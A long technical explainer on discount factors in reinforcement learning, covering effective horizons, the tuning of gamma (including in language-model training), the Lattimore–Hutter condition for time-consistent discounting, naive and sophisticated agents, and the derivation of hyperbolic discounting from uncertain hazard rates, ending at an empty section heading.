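# Discount factors, hyperbolic discounting and time consistency in reinforcement learning agents

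## Discount factors and how far ahead an agent looks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, a weighted sum of future rewards:

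G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 after one step and about 3.5 after ten. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts, and some researchers have proposed myopia as a safety measure. With γ = 1, delay makes no difference. This geometric rule is the standard one, though there are other discount functions, such as hyperbolic ones.

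A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the return finite for an agent that runs without end. Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 at every step both have an infinite return, so their returns can't be used to rank them. With discounting, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so if no reward exceeds Rmax, no return exceeds Rmax/(1−γ). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that tasks of finite length don't need discounting for this purpose, because their return is finite even at γ = 1.

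The discount factor also makes the return easier to compute. Everything after the first reward carries at least one factor of γ, so the value V(s) of a state, meaning the expected return from that state under a given policy, obeys a recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E averages over chance. Learning algorithms turn this equation into an update. They start from arbitrary guesses for V, replace each guess with the right-hand side, and repeat. Suppose every guess is wrong by at most 10. The error enters the right-hand side only through γV(s′), so each new guess is wrong by at most 10γ, and the errors shrink by a factor of γ in every round. A hundredfold reduction takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the guarantee disappears. A state that always leads back to itself with a reward of 1 would need V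 = 1 + V, which has no solution.

Many algorithms learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value, without further planning.

### The effective horizon

Researchers often summarise γ by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. A discounting agent's weights on all future rewards sum to this number, which is also the total weight an undiscounted agent would give to rewards over that many steps.

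Rewards beyond the effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps still count. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away carry 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the total weight, and the share beyond the effective horizon is about the same for every γ close to 1. If rewards are at most 1, those after the first n steps add at most γⁿ/(1−γ) to the discounted return. At γ = 0.99, this bound falls below 1 only after about 459 steps, more than four times the effective horizon.

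| γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Share of weight beyond it | Steps until the tail is worth less than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 6,905 |

The weights in a discounted sum fade gradually, but some planning programs impose a cut-off. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) mentions tree-search planners such as UCT, which simulate many possible futures from the current state and usually stop each simulation at a depth of 1/(1−γ).

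Although the weight on future rewards fades gradually, a small change in γ can change behaviour abruptly. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two planners on tasks where an agent can gather observations before committing. One planner maximises only reward, and the other also values reducing its uncertainty. At γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically on a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown payoffs). Each made about two observations, because the benefit of more was too distant to affect their choices. At γ = 0.99, the planner that values information succeeded 22 percentage points more often. Most of the change came between γ = 0.95 and 0.99, or effective horizons of 20 and 100 steps.

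Raising γ does not always make an agent more willing to wait. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small example. At a fork, the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The left branch has a Q-value of 10 for every γ, and the right branch has a Q-value of 50γ − 50γ². The two are equal when γ² − γ + 0.2 = 0, which has solutions at about 0.28 and 0.72, and the right branch is better only between them. Below 0.28, the reward of 50 is discounted too heavily to compete with an immediate 10. In the middle range, the reward keeps much of its value and the later loss is discounted noticeably more. Above 0.72, the loss is discounted so little that it cancels most of the gain. Agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 therefore both value the right branch at 4.5 and go left.

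In a companion example, the right branch holds a single distant reward with a discounted value of 200γ⁴. The agent switches its choice only once, at about γ = 0.47, and takes the right branch at all higher values. So the effect of a larger γ depends on the order in which gains and losses arrive.

### A part of the task, or a setting of the algorithm

The examples so far treat γ as part of the task, where it measures how much later rewards matter, perhaps because money earns interest or because the agent may not survive to collect them. Changing γ then changes which behaviour is best. In practice, engineers often tune γ as a setting of the learning algorithm and judge the resulting policy by a separate standard, such as total score. A γ that differs from the task's own discount factor may then produce a better policy by that standard.

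Jiang and colleagues gave the classic explanation of how this can happen. They separate the evaluation discount factor γ_eval, which belongs to the task, from the discount factor γ that the agent uses in planning. The agent does not know how its environment works. It estimates a model from n samples of each action in each state, computes the best policy for that model at γ, and then earns its return in the real environment at γ_eval. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared with the truly best policy is at most

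Rmax · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) · √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π| / δ) / 2n )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The part before the plus sign is the cost of short-sightedness. It equals Rmax times the difference between the two effective horizons, and it vanishes when γ reaches γ_eval. The part after the plus sign is the cost of planning with a faulty model; it grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate. An intermediate γ therefore gives the smallest bound, and the best γ rises with the amount of data.

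The quantity |Π| links this result to overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise in a small dataset. It is the number of policies that could be optimal at a given γ under at least one possible set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy (barring ties), which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The set never loses a policy as γ grows, and for γ close enough to 1 it contains at least |A| to the power |S| − 2 policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible. A planner with a long horizon therefore has more policies to choose from, and more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

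The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the loss from short-sightedness alone is bounded at 90 Rmax, while no policy can lose more than 100 Rmax. The experiments are stronger evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, set γ_eval to 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. On average, the best planning γ was well below 0.99 at every data size and rose with the amount of data. The same pattern appeared with UCT on a larger problem, where the planner had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. An intermediate search depth scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations went from 5,000 to 100,000.

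The pattern also holds for current neural world models. In *HaM-World* (2026), a planner that searches inside a learned simulation of its environment did best with a horizon of 6 to 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, it scored 9% to 86% lower than at its normal setting on three of the four tasks, as prediction errors compounded.

Samiei and colleagues looked for the best γ for an agent that learns directly from experience, without a model. Their agent forages on a 25-by-25 grid for 40 items worth 1 each, scattered around two centres. They trained it with ten discount factors, from 0.5 to 1, and scored it by the items it collected and its reward per step. When the items lay close to the two centres, the best γ was 0.938, an effective horizon of about 16 steps. When the items were more dispersed, it was 0.969, or about 32 steps. Making rewards sparser also raised the best γ. Neither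 score involves discounting, so γ = 1 matches the stated aim most closely, yet the agent foraged better with a much shorter horizon. The best horizon was 128 steps on a grid task with a large prize that disappears after a time limit, and anywhere from 32 to 512 steps on one where the agent must reach a goal among lava cells.

Because no single discount factor suits every task, they also built an agent that learns which horizon to use. It keeps a separate set of Q-values for each discount factor. A small network weights these sets according to the current state, and the agent acts on the weighted average. Over a sequence of three tasks, it matched the best single discount factors in total return, with scores between 36 and 40, without manual tuning. However, it did not reliably select the best horizons. On the third task, five of the ten training runs put most weight on discount factors that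 do worse on their own, and the agent often missed some of the smaller rewards. The tasks use small grids on which the agent can store a value for every position, so the method has not yet been shown to work at scale.

A short horizon doesn't always help either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust an evolutionary search algorithm while it runs. Some runs last far longer than others, and in this setting a conventional discount factor consistently hurt performance. Setting γ = 1 solved the problem for an agent that learns Q-values, but it led to very noisy estimates in PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly.

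Besides adding noise, a long horizon can make a policy worse at reaching nearby goals. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) used γ to set how distant a simulated robot's training goals were, then tested the robot only on nearby goals. As γ rose, policies trained by imitation became much worse at these goals, and policies trained by reinforcement learning became somewhat worse. Their explanation is that many different first moves can lead to the same distant goal, so the policy learns little from that goal about what to do next.

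### Discounting in the training of language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models, usually with γ = 1. In the standard formulation, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a single reward arrives at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They find that nearly all training frameworks leave this reward undiscounted and that researchers have rarely tried anything else. The reason is that discounting would nearly eliminate the reward for a long answer. With γ = 0.99 per token, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would receive a reward of about 0.00004. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the same reason, that γ = 1 avoids penalising long answers relative to short ones. Most proofs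 that policy-gradient methods converge assume γ < 1, as Lee and Ryu (2025) note in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, where they provide an analysis that doesn't need this assumption.

With γ = 1, the horizon is the length of the episode. Every reward before the end counts in full, and nothing after it counts. This is a true cut-off, unlike 1/(1−γ), but its position is not fixed in advance. The episode ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a limit the developers set, so within that limit the model's policy determines the horizon.

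A discount factor slightly below 1 can therefore serve as a mild pressure towards brevity. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning and left the reward for correct formatting alone. For γ close to 1, the return of a policy is approximately

p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

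where p is the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the successful attempts. When γ is close enough to 1 the bracket hardly differs between policies, so accuracy decides, and length only breaks ties. Further from 1 the order can flip. In a simplified version of their own example, one policy always succeeds and earns γ², while another stops a step earlier, succeeds nine times in ten and earns 0.9γ on average. The hastier policy wins whenever γ is below 0.9.

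Ayoub and colleagues tried several discount factors and selected the one that gave the shortest responses while keeping accuracy in training no worse than without discounting. With discounting, the average response of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 218 tokens to 170, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH problems, its responses fell from 491 tokens to 385, and its accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 64.8% without discounting. A sweep with a smaller model confirmed that setting γ too low reduces accuracy.

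Discounting can hurt performance more when agents act over many turns. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained language models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps to carry out everyday requests. They use γ = 1, since the limit on turns keeps the return finite. When they discounted by 0.95 per turn instead, agents at all three model sizes took fewer turns and failed more of the hard tasks. At 0.95, a reward 40 turns away keeps only 13% of its value. This is much steeper than the near-1 discounting with which Ayoub and colleagues found that brevity did not hurt performance.

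Discounting can help when the best solution is also short. In an experiment from *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for language-model agents, a small model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. Smaller values of γ led it to use fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 needed when halving the range each time.

In all of these cases, the size of a step matters as much as the value of γ. A discount of 0.95 per turn, with turns of 200 tokens, corresponds to about 0.9997 per token. Two values of γ are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of step.

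### A second meaning of "effective horizon"

The phrase "effective horizon" also has a meaning unrelated to γ. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) use it for a property of the task, which is roughly how many steps of exhaustive lookahead an agent needs to find the best next action if it judges everything beyond those steps by playing at random.

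Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon H using a simple algorithm. At each point in the episode, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations to the end, and picks the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions and an episode of T steps, this takes T²·Aᵏ·m steps of experience. H is the smallest achievable value of k + log_A(m), so the algorithm takes T²·A^H steps at that value. In the worst case, a learner has to try nearly all of the A^T possible action sequences. The hope is that H is much smaller than T on the tasks people care about.

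To find out, they mapped every state and transition of 155 deterministic environments, most of them from Atari and other video games and some with tens of millions of states. In about two-thirds of these, an agent can identify the best action in every state by looking one step ahead and assuming random play after that. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property and in only 15 of the 51 without it. Across the environments that PPO solved, the training time predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual training time, against 0.69 for the best of the earlier theoretical predictions. For DQN, a method that learns Q-values, the figures were 0.74 and 0.58. The evidence covers only deterministic environments with a limited set of actions. Computing H also requires a complete map of the environment, so for now H is more useful for explaining why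 some tasks are hard than for planning a training run.

The two meanings of horizon can give very different lengths when rewards are delayed. Suppose each correct action adds 1 to a total reward that the agent receives only at the end of the episode. Measured by 1/(1−γ), this task needs a long horizon. With γ = 0.9 and an episode of 200 steps, the final reward would be discounted to almost nothing at the start, and a tiny earlier reward would outweigh it. Yet H stays small and barely grows with the length of the episode, because random play after each possible first action is enough to show which one adds to the total. If instead only one exact sequence of actions is rewarded, H is about as long as the episode, and setting γ = 1 does not make the search easier.

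## Which discount functions keep an agent's plans consistent

The discount function determines both how far ahead an agent looks and whether it keeps to its own plans. Suppose an agent gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1+0.2t), a form of hyperbolic discounting. It chooses 100 today over 110 tomorrow, because the 110 is worth only 110/1.2 = 91.7. But it prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, because the 110 is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3 and the 100 is worth 100/7 = 14.3. If the agent can choose again as the dates approach, it will change its mind even though it has learned nothing new. Five days before the first payment, both options are worth 50, and after that the 100 is worth more.

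Many people say they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this example.

Geometric discounting cannot produce this reversal. One more day of delay always multiplies the weight by γ, so the 110 is worth 1.1γ times as much as the 100 whether the payments are a day or a year away. An agent with γ above 0.909 always waits for the 110, and an agent with a lower γ always takes the 100.

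### The condition for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly which discount functions rule out such changes of mind. In their model the agent may use different weights at every age. At step k it has a discount vector dₖ, whose entry dₖ(t) is the weight it gives to a reward at step t, and it values its future at

Vₖ = dₖ(k)·rₖ + dₖ(k+1)·rₖ₊₁ + dₖ(k+2)·rₖ₊₂ + …

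In the special case of a sliding discount function, dₖ(t) depends only on the delay t − k, so the agent restarts the same curve at every step. The general model also covers agents that become more or less patient with age.

A policy in this model specifies an action for every possible history, so it already includes the agent's reactions to news, and acting on a new observation does not count as a change of plan. Discounting is time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best by the first discount vector are also the best by every later one. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when, for each step k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

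dₖ(t) = αₖ · d₁(t) for all t ≥ k.

For an agent's plans to stay consistent, the ratio between the discount weights on any two future dates has to stay the same as the agent ages, though the weights may all grow or shrink by the same factor.

One half of the proof is that multiplying all the remaining weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of plans does not change. The other half uses a choice between a reward of r at step t₁ and a reward of 1 at a later step t₂. At step k, the agent prefers the earlier reward if r is greater than dₖ(t₂)/dₖ(t₁). If this ratio differs between step 1 and step k, setting r halfway between the two values makes the agent plan at step 1 to take one reward and then choose the other at step k. In the opening example, the ratio is 7/7.2 = 0.97 when the payments are 30 and 31 days away and 1/1.2 = 0.83 on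 the day of the first payment. The agent changes its mind because the ratio of the payments, 100/110 = 0.91, lies between these two values.

The theorem also gives a short proof of a much older result by the economist Strotz (1955), who showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind of sliding discounting. Let w(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away. A reward that is n steps away at step 2 was n + 1 steps away at step 1, so consistency requires w(n) = α·w(n+1) for every n. Each further step of delay divides the weight by the same α, so w(n) = w(0)·γⁿ with γ = 1/α. Strotz worked in continuous time but explained the idea with calendar years. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years has not changed.

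Strotz's result depends on the weights being tied to the delay from the present. He distinguished between valuing a glass of champagne next September 26 according to how far off the day is and valuing it because the day is his birthday. A weight based on the date itself does not change as the date approaches. An agent can therefore use a discount curve of any shape and remain consistent, provided that it assigns a weight to each date once and never changes it. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this kind of discounting, giving the reward at each step a fixed weight regardless of the current step.

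An agent's plans stay consistent even under hyperbolic discounting if it measures every delay from the beginning of its life and never restarts the curve. The agent must then keep track of time, because the best action in a state may depend on the step number. Tracking time can be worthwhile. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a time-consistent learning method for general discount functions reached high returns faster than a time-inconsistent baseline, and the advantage also held in Atari games.

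Economists distinguish three easily confused properties: time consistency, time invariance and stationarity. Preferences are time-invariant if the agent applies the same weights to the same delays at every age, as in sliding discounting. They are stationary if, at any one moment, adding the same delay to two rewards leaves their ranking unchanged. Millner and Heal (2018) show that any two of these properties imply the third. Sliding hyperbolic discounting has only time invariance. Geometric discounting has only stationarity if γ changes with the agent's age, and all three properties if γ is fixed.

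In studies of people, a preference reversal among answers given on a single day shows that preferences are not stationary, but not that anyone later changed their mind. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) reports experiments that could distinguish stationarity from time consistency. At least half of the subjects were time-consistent. About half of the rest had stationary preferences, so a hyperbolic curve cannot explain their inconsistency.

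### Comparing discount functions

Lattimore and Hutter apply their condition to six common cases. In the table, κ sets how steep the hyperbolic curve is.

| Discounting | Weight at step k on a reward at step t | Time-consistent? | How far ahead the agent looks as it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | No | Always H steps |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | Yes | Fewer steps as m approaches |
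| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No | Same curve at every age, with no finite effective horizon |
| Geometric | γᵗ | Yes | Always the same distance |
| Power | 1/t^β, with β > 1 | Yes | Further, in proportion to age |
| None | 1 | Yes | Without limit at every age |

For a reward at time t and an agent planning at time k, the geometric weight can be written as γᵗ or γᵗ⁻ᵏ without changing the agent's plans, because the two differ only by the factor γᵏ, which is the same for all future rewards. Geometric weights arise when the agent has a constant probability 1 − γ of not surviving each step. Uncertainty about that probability can produce a hyperbolic curve instead.

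The constant-horizon and fixed-lifetime agents both give full weight to rewards up to an end date and none to rewards after it, but only the fixed-lifetime agent is consistent, because its end date doesn't change. The constant-horizon agent's end date moves one step later at every time step, so the agent can come to give full weight to a reward it previously ignored.

A myopic agent (γ = 0) is a constant-horizon agent with H = 1, and it fails the condition. At step 1 it gives a reward at step 2 a weight of 0, but at step 2 it gives the same reward a weight of 1, and no multiple of 0 equals 1. This failure is less worrying because at step 1 the agent is indifferent to everything that happens later, so it never abandons a plan that it strictly preferred.

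Hyperbolic and undiscounted weights add up to infinity over an endless future. For these cases, Lattimore and Hutter allow only environments in which the rewards still obtainable shrink towards zero. Without some such restriction, a best policy may not exist.

Power discounting is the least familiar of the consistent kinds. With β = 2, an agent gives the next step's reward 25% of the weight of an immediate one at step 1, and 98% at step 100. The agent becomes much more patient, but its plans stay consistent because at step 1 it already weighted the rewards at steps 100 and 101 in that same proportion. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures the horizon as the number of steps that hold half of the remaining weight. For β = 2, this is roughly the agent's age, so at step 100 half the weight falls on about the next 100 steps. For geometric discounting with γ =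 0.95, it is about 14 steps at every age.

With a growing horizon, the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance, and the agent has more reason to explore. An agent that discounts geometrically gains little from knowledge that brings reward only much later. On a bandit task, it may permanently settle on an inferior option, even if it reasons perfectly about the evidence it has. Hutter notes that this can happen at any γ below 1, and that power discounting with β = 2 avoids it.

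The growing horizon also makes some proofs harder. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that a theoretical agent can come close to optimal behaviour in a very wide class of environments without learning a model of them. They extend the result from geometric discounting to other time-consistent discount functions that decay at least geometrically fast. Their proof needs an upper limit on the effective horizon, so it doesn't cover power discounting, where the horizon grows without limit.

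### What inconsistency can cost

Lattimore and Hutter use a simple task to show how bad inconsistency can be. The agent may exit once, at any step. It receives a reward of 1/2 for exiting at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, and no reward for waiting.

A constant-horizon agent with H = 2 counts only the current reward and the next one. At the first step, it can exit for 1/2 or wait and exit for 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At the second step, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. The next reward is always larger, so the agent never exits and receives nothing.

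A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 assigns values of 0.450, 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525 to exiting at steps one to four. It plans to exit at the third step, and when it gets there it still prefers 3/4 now to waiting one more step for 4/5, which is worth 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72. With γ = 0.99 it would wait until the ninth or tenth step, which it values equally. An undiscounted agent with no time limit has no best plan here, because exiting one step later is always better.

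An inconsistent discount function causes trouble only on some tasks. With the hyperbolic weights from the opening example, an agent at the first step plans to exit at the second, and it does so. Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that they seem rarely to be seriously inconsistent, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting one more step.

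They also prove a continuity theorem, which limits the damage when discounting is nearly consistent. Compare an agent that re-plans at every step with one that keeps to its first plan, and measure both by the weights of the first step. The loss from re-planning is at most

ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T₋₁

where Δₖ adds up the absolute differences between the weights used at steps k and k + 1 on all rewards from step k + 1 onwards, and T is the first step from which the agent could still collect no more than ε. Rounding errors in γ make every Δ tiny, so they cannot seriously distort behaviour. For the agent that looks two steps ahead, every Δ is 1, as large as the largest possible reward, and the theorem offers little protection.

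The theorem also applies to a planner that discounts geometrically but looks only N steps ahead. With γ = 0.9 and all the weights summing to 9, the bound on the loss is about 2.1 for N = 10 and about 0.05 for N = 50. Planners that stop at a depth of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps here, therefore get only a loose guarantee, but searching several times deeper makes the loss negligible.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in simulation. Their agent knows how its environment works and plans by tree search. At each step it can take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000 that requires six steps in a row. Geometric discounting produced no inconsistent actions at any γ from 0.1 to 1. Under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1.8, the agent planned at each of 200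 steps to take the 4 once more and then work towards the 1,000, but it never did. Neither the other values of κ tested nor power discounting produced inconsistent actions. Under power discounting, the agent collected small rewards for about 100 steps and then gradually switched to the large one.

These results match the theory on which functions are consistent, but the discount functions alone do not explain them. At κ = 1.8, setting off at once is worth 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100, while taking the 4 and setting off a step later is worth about 89, so an exact planner would not have procrastinated. An exact planner with the power function they used would not have spent 100 steps on small rewards either. The approximate search, or some detail of the program, must have contributed to both results.

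### An agent that knows it will change its mind

An agent with inconsistent discounting can still take its future changes of mind into account. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of agent. A pre-committed agent makes the best plan at the start and follows it even if its preferences change. A naive agent re-plans at every step as if it would never re-plan again. A sophisticated agent looks for a plan it will have no incentive to abandon.

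An example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows how naive, pre-committed and sophisticated agents behave differently. The agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t). The rewards are −1 for buying the chance to exercise, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the results, and 0 for going home. Before buying, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. The naive agent buys and then goes home, so it spends 1 and gets nothing in return. The pre-committed agent buys and exercises. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and does not buy.

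Strotz already described both remedies. His example of pre-commitment was his choice to receive his salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. He thought people would bind themselves more often if the future were certain, but uncertainty gives them a reason to keep their options open. The second remedy, for an agent that cannot bind itself, is to choose the best plan among those it will actually carry out.

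Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses one action and judges the outcome by its own discount vector. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after any history, no player could do better by changing its own action while the others follow the policy. If the game has a last step, an equilibrium can be found by backward induction, which starts with the last player's best action and works back to the first.

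An endless game has no last step to work backwards from, so Lattimore and Hutter cut the game off after 1, 2, 3 and more steps, set all later rewards to zero, and take an equilibrium of each shortened game. Because the numbers of actions and observations are finite, some sequence of these equilibria agrees on longer and longer opening stretches and so converges to a single policy. They also assume that, for each player, the total value obtainable after a given step shrinks to zero as that step gets later. Later cut-offs therefore have less and less effect on each player's value, and the limiting policy is an equilibrium of the full game.

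A sophisticated agent may behave in a way that no single discount vector could produce. In one example, the agent chooses between taking 4 now and collecting 1, 1 and 3 over three steps. If its next self would abandon the longer course for an immediate reward of 3, the agent takes the 4. If that immediate reward is only 1, its next self would stay on course, so the agent chooses the longer option. The size of the immediate reward therefore changes the agent's choice, even though the agent never takes that reward.

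There can also be several equilibria with different outcomes. In the exit task, the agent that looks two steps ahead has two. It can exit at any odd-numbered step, and so receive 1/2 at the first step, or exit at any even-numbered step, and so receive 2/3 at the second. Both are stable because each player prefers to wait if it expects the next one to exit, and to exit otherwise. The first player would prefer the second equilibrium, but the definition does not include a way for the players to agree on it. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use consistent discounting.

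Finding an equilibrium can be hard too. Lattimore and Hutter proved that one exists but gave no way to compute it. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for some agents that discount geometrically at every step but with a γ that changes over time. For example, an agent with γ = 0.95 today prefers 110 at step 4 to 100 at step 3, but if its γ falls to 0.75 at the next step, it prefers the 100. The method works when γ converges to a limit, except for a finite set of limits at which different policies tie. From some step on, all players can use the same policy, and backward induction gives the earlier actions.

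But the number of steps to work through can be enormous. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, meaning that in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This holds even if γ stays constant until a known step and then drops to 0. If γ is constant throughout, the time needed to find an optimal policy grows only polynomially.

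Approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating, exist even at the exceptional limits. They are quicker to find if γ converges quickly. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) takes another approach to proving that equilibria exist and computing them. It adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and also covers sources of inconsistency other than discounting.

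## Hyperbolic discounting in learning agents

An agent that applies a hyperbolic discount curve afresh from the current moment at every step can change its plan without learning anything new. The curve still follows from ordinary reasoning about risk, as Sozou showed in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998). Fedus, Gelada and colleagues used this derivation to build a learning agent in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019).

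### Deriving the curve from risk

Suppose that a future reward is worth something only if the agent survives to collect it. A risk-neutral agent should then multiply a reward at time t by the probability s(t) of surviving until t. If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, this probability is

s(t) = e^(−λt) = γᵗ, with γ = e^(−λ).

This is ordinary geometric discounting.

Now suppose that the hazard rate is constant but unknown. The agent considers low rates more likely than high ones, and its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the survival probability over these beliefs gives the hyperbolic curve:

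s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

With k = 0.05, this agent gives a reward 100 steps away a weight of 1/6, or about 17%. An agent that knew the hazard rate was exactly 0.05 would give it a weight of 0.7%. The weights differ because the first agent's hazard rate may be much lower than 0.05, which would give it a good chance of lasting 100 steps. Other beliefs about the hazard rate produce other discount curves. For example, if every hazard rate from 0 to k is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

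Survival is also evidence about the hazard rate. By Bayes' rule, an agent that is still alive at time τ should lower its average estimate from k to k/(1+kτ). Its probability of surviving until a later time T is now

s(T)/s(τ) = (1 + kτ)/(1 + kT).

At any given τ, the numerator is the same for all future rewards, so the new weights are a multiple of the original ones. This is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

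In the earlier choice between 100 in 30 days and 110 in 31 days, with k = 0.2 per day, an agent that restarts the curve changes its mind and takes the 100. If it updates its beliefs instead, its estimate of the hazard rate falls from 0.2 to about 0.029 per day by day 30. It then values the 110 at 110 × 7/7.2 = 106.9 and waits, as planned. The reversal occurs because restarting the curve ignores the evidence from 30 days of survival. Restarting makes sense only when the agent faces a new, unknown hazard rate, such as at the start of a new episode.

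Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves a general version of this result for any survival curve that falls steadily from 1 towards 0. If people discount only because of this risk, update their survival probabilities as time passes and maximise expected utility, they never reverse a preference. Saito concludes that theories like Sozou's cannot explain why people reverse their preferences.

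Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, make the same objection with an example about taxes. In February, many people would rather do seven hours of tax work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they want to postpone it. In Sozou's model, their estimate of the hazard rate falls as they wait, so they discount the later date less and should become more determined to do the work on April 1. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings in the literature, of which Sozou's model explains only the first: greater patience in a separate choice between more distant rewards, and growing impatience as the same rewards draw nearer.

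Uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can also explain growing impatience. Suppose a bird can wait at only one of two bushes. The raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen in 5 days, while the blackberries are worth 140 and should ripen in 10. Each bush also has a 5% chance of ripening on any earlier day, and crows may eat the fruit first, with a hazard rate of 0.1 per day. At the start, the blackberries are worth 70 to the bird and the raspberries 65. If neither bush has ripened just before day 5, the raspberries are worth 100 and the blackberries only 93, because the blackberries have lost part of their chance of ripening early. A bird that can choose again should switch to the raspberries. This reversal is consistent because the bird has learned that neither bush ripened early.

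### An agent with many discount factors

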